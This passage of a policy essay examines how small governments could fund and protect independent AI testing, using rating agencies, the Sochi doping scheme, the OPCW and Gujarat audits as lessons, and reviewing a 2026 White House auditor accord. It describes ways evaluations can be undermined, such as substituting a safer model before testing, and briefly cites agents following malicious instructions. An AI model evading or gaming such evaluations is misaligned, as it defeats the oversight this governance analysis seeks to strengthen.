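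Voluntary funds are easier to start but less secure. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the removal of posts, but the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets its money from the US government and carmakers. One committee oversees its research and another reviews it, and both are independent of the sponsors and of each other. A pool could copy that separation even if all its money came from governments.

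### Why a small jurisdiction cannot simply copy the levy

The American levies work because companies can't easily do without American investors or patients. Iceland has no such leverage over a developer in California. If the developer refused to pay, Iceland could ban its products, but the ban would probably hurt Icelandic schools more than the developer.

One way round this is to act through a larger market. The EU could impose a levy on the biggest developers on behalf of Malta and Latvia, although it would need a new law. The fund would also need to reserve some money for small languages. Otherwise its administrator could easily spend everything on risks that matter in every country, which are important, and never test the Maltese essay marker.

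Another option is to charge whoever sells the product locally. A reseller in Reykjavík has an office and a bank account there, so the government can collect from it without help from California. This works only where there is a reseller, and a small local company might have to pay for tests of a model it did not build. Fees that rise with sales would at least limit that burden.

The simplest version is a surcharge on the government's own AI contracts. In the pool of ten, a small member's subscription is €0.32 million a year. A 2% surcharge would cover that if the member spent €16 million a year on AI products. Suppliers would probably raise their prices to match, so taxpayers would bear most of the cost. The surcharge would still be useful, because funding for testing would grow as the government bought more AI and would not depend on a new decision every year. But it would raise nothing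 from free products, which teachers may use as much as the ones their ministry pays for.

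## Keeping the testers independent

Secure funding keeps a testing body open, but it doesn't protect the staff from pressure. A pool should expect pressure from the companies whose products it tests, from the government of the country where its testers work, and from the member that contributes most. Respected institutions in other fields have given in to each of these kinds of pressure.

### Rating agencies before 2008

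Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. They used to sell their ratings to investors by subscription, but in the early 1970s they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans together and sold investors shares of the income. Many pension funds would buy only securities with a high rating. A bank could show a planned bundle to several rating agencies, hear what rating each was likely to give, and hire the most generous. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the securities that received the top rating in 2006, 83% later lost it.

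The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once. Better evidence on the effect of payment comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the ratings that the two agencies gave to the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower on average while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

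A supplier that can choose which tester's result to publish can bias the published figure even if every tester is honest. Suppose a translation system makes misleading errors in 5% of passages, and three honest testers each estimate the rate with a typical random error of one percentage point. Their estimates are right on average. But if the supplier sees all three and publishes only the lowest, the published figure will average about 4.2%.

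In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission barred credit rating agencies from rating a financial product if they had advised the bank on its design. This removed one conflict of interest, but banks still chose and paid the agencies. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new product. The final law asked the commission to study the idea first, and the commission never set up the board.

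AI evaluators have even fewer large clients than the rating agencies had. The EU avoids this dependence in its shared facilities by letting only public authorities order tests. But even a public tester needs developers' permission to examine unreleased models. Adan and colleagues cite research on "structural capture", in which researchers who rely on a company's resources feel pressure, even without censorship, to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access.

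Companies can also influence which risks evaluators look for. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Evaluators who organised their work around that threshold would have no reason to test an AI system that marks Maltese essays.

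### The auditors in the White House accord

Six American companies are now hiring outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Their leaders signed it with the president on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their most advanced models, including for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

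The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The first deadlines were set on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so a company can meet the December commitment by signing a contract.

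The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might examine controls it helped design, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of the audit. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

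Two of the companies have already announced their evaluators. Anthropic's are Accenture, METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Anthropic's stated policy is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company, but they can have other ties to it. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is already the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is big enough to survive the loss of that business, but the unit that does the evaluations may not be.

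OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November and presented this as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access OpenAI promised in September.

The two companies had also promised evaluators editorial freedom, then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but applying it to whole organisations would make each evaluator depend more heavily on a single client.

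By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that evaluators who have worked with Anthropic before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that new firms need Anthropic's approval for their reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but does not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

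A foreign government can't rely on such an audit just because it has taken place. The company chooses the auditor, the report goes to the company's board, and no foreign authority has a right to read it. Even a thorough audit would mostly show whether the developer's controls work, and would reveal little about errors in an Icelandic science book. It would be useful for assessing dangerous capabilities that a small state cannot test itself, if the auditor publishes its conclusions and the terms of its contract. A ministry could ask the supplier for both before signing.

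### The Moscow anti-doping laboratory

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had accredited the laboratory that tested athletes at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, and foreign specialists worked there. In 2013, WADA had threatened to suspend the Sochi laboratory's parent laboratory in Moscow over unreliable results. The Moscow laboratory made the improvements WADA demanded and kept its accreditation.

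Each athlete's urine went into two bottles, one for testing and one for a later check, with caps that were supposed to break if anyone opened them. At night, after the foreign specialists had left, staff passed chosen samples through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, took the sealed bottles to a building next door, where his colleagues had found a way to remove the caps. Staff then replaced the urine with clean urine the athlete had provided months earlier, adding salt or water to match the measurements on the athlete's form. The laboratory tested the substituted urine accurately and reported a negative result.

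Whistleblowers exposed this, not inspectors. In December 2014 the German broadcaster ARD showed a documentary based on evidence from two Russians, a former anti-doping agency official and his wife, a runner. WADA appointed a commission, which reported in November 2015 that the Moscow laboratory had destroyed more than 1,400 samples shortly before a WADA visit. The laboratory lost its accreditation. Its director, Grigory Rodchenkov, fled to the United States and described the Sochi operation to *The New York Times* in May 2016.

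Rodchenkov had taken part in the fraud, so his word alone was weak evidence. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA, arranged for stored sample bottles to be examined. Examiners found scratches inside the caps, salt levels that no human body produces, and male DNA in samples from two women. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport still overturned the penalties of 28 Russian athletes, because proof of the scheme did not establish that each of them had used it.

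WADA has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and strengthened its investigations department. Its laboratory standard requires laboratories to be independent, in administration and daily work, of any organisation that could put undue pressure on them. A new International Testing Agency took over the Olympic testing programme, starting with the Tokyo Games. These changes make it harder for a host to interfere, but no rule can keep a determined security service out of a building in its own country. When the Russian authorities finally gave WADA the Moscow laboratory's data in January 2019, somebody had deleted and altered some of the records. WADA could prove this because a whistleblower had given it an earlier copy.

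An AI institute's host could interfere more easily, since editing a file leaves no physical marks. The institute should therefore send its saved answers to a partner abroad as soon as a test ends. If the answers are too sensitive to send, it can send a hash of the file. Neither precaution helps if somebody substitutes a safer model before the test, much as the FSB swapped the urine samples. A second institute would have to obtain the model separately to detect the substitution.

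### When the largest member objects

In 2002, the members of the OPCW, whose laboratories test for chemical weapons, dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. They had re-elected him unanimously in 2000. The United States, which paid about 22% of the OPCW's budget, had campaigned for his removal and accused him of mismanagement. Bustani believed that American officials objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have sent OPCW inspectors there as the United States prepared for war. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but by then his successor had been in office for a year.

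A 22% share is below the 25% cap in the funding example, so capping each member's contribution would not by itself protect a director. The voting rule matters too. Only about a third of the OPCW's members voted to remove Bustani, so the motion would have failed if it had needed votes from two-thirds of all members.

A large member can also influence the choice of tests. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. When presenting the results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted. The tests may well have been sound, and they included American models for comparison. But American AI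 is also foreign to most governments, and a pool that borrows such results is relying on the US government's choice of what to test.

To prevent this in a pool, the members could vote on most of the yearly programme and reserve a fixed share, perhaps a fifth, for tests that any single member may request. Otherwise a coalition of larger states could vote every year to postpone testing the Maltese essay marker.

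The hardest case for a pool is a bad test result for a developer in the host country. Suppose the institute finds that the developer's newest model is effective at helping people attack hospital computers. The trade ministry worries about exports, and the security service asks for silence until the company has fixed the problem. Publishing the details might help attackers, which can justify a short delay. But officials could use the same argument to withhold an embarrassing result for years.

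Governments already ask outsiders to accept this kind of judgement on trust. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House and the six companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may be right, but officials in Reykjavík or Valletta cannot check it without seeing the discoveries.

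A pool could let the host delay technical details for up to 60 days, while telling every member at once which product has a serious fault and what precautions to take. However, national secrecy law overrides any agreement between the members and may expose the institute's staff to prosecution. If it blocked a warning, the members would depend on an institute in another country to find the same fault.

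### Rules for a pool

A director who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please the governments that will vote on it. A single fixed term of about seven years removes this incentive. The rules should also list the grounds for dismissal, such as misconduct, and give the director a hearing before people the members do not employ. But a large member can still insist on a compliant candidate or cut the budget.

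Banning a testing body from selling advice to the companies it tests would stop it from judging its own work, though it should still be free to explain a fault to a developer. The ban doesn't cover advice that its staff sell after they leave. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that credit analysts who moved to companies they had rated gave those companies inflated ratings before the move. A pool could bar staff from testing a company's systems while they negotiate a job there, and make them wait a year before joining it. A longer wait might discourage good applicants. In AI, evaluators and developers also share friends and ideas about risk. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that this could produce a "monoculture", which no employment contract would prevent.

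Separate bodies should pay for the tests, carry them out and accredit the testers. A body that does all three can cancel an inconvenient test to save money, and it has little reason to find fault with its own laboratory. Ten small governments could arrange this without founding three organisations. A small secretariat could hold the money, existing institutes could do the tests, and a national accreditation body could assess the institutes. The secretariat would need a duty to pass on complaints, which the inspectors at Maryland General Hospital failed to do.

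Disputes also need a separate judge. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority with the final say on access to information. If a company rejects a finding, a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original test would review it, and the fund's protected reserve would pay for the review. The idea comes from British financial regulation, where the regulator can order an independent expert review of a firm.

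The best evidence for assigning work at random comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required yearly pollution audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some measurements. In the second year, it also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

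Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% actually did. Auditors in the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. A pool could adopt all the changes for tests in widely spoken languages, but it might have only one institute qualified to test in Icelandic, which would rule out random assignment.

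Two bodies can also do the same test without seeing each other's results, as the OPCW's laboratories do. This protects best against pressure if the bodies are in different countries and have different clients. It roughly doubles the cost, so a pool might repeat every test of dangerous capabilities but only a random tenth of the rest. If an institute softened five of the other reports in a year, the chance that the second body would repeat at least one of those tests is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten softened reports, it is about 65%. Random repeats are therefore more likely to catch an institute that softens reports regularly than one that does a single favour, and anyone who asks for a favour will probably ask about an important case. Members should therefore be able to demand a repeat whenever a result surprises them.

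Each member also needs the right to publish the results and repeat the test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access. But a government that serves 400,000 people may not dare to publish a bad result about a powerful ally's leading company. Publishing results automatically after a set period would help, because no single member would have to make the decision or take the blame.

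### Public institutes and private evaluators

Some people would object that public testers are no more neutral than private ones. The Moscow laboratory belonged to the state, and the CDC at first apparently blamed local laboratories for a fault in its own COVID-19 test. Private evaluators can pay specialists more and may find it easier to refuse a minister's request. If several compete, a careless one can lose customers. METR, a private non-profit, has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report in terms that a national institute might have avoided.

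Competition improves accuracy only if the customers want accuracy. Bond issuers pay for their own credit ratings, and they preferred high ratings to accurate ones when Fitch began taking business from Moody's and S&P. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that where Fitch grew stronger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

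Competition between testers works better when their customers are the people buying the product. Stiftung Warentest, a consumer organisation that the West German government founded in 1964, buys products anonymously in shops and carries no advertising in its magazines. Its readers want to know which washing machines break down. An education ministry choosing an AI system also wants to know about its faults before signing a contract, but less so afterwards, when a bad result would embarrass the minister.

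A pool can therefore use private evaluators if it chooses and pays them itself. It should avoid relying on just one, which could in effect become a regulator, as critics of the American health laboratories feared. For the most important findings, it could pair a public institute with a private evaluator in another country. The institute's government would have little influence over the evaluator, and a developer that was a major client of the evaluator would have less influence over the institute. The developer could still refuse both of them access to an unreleased model. It would have much less power over a test of Icelandic textbook translation, which both could run through ordinary paid accounts.
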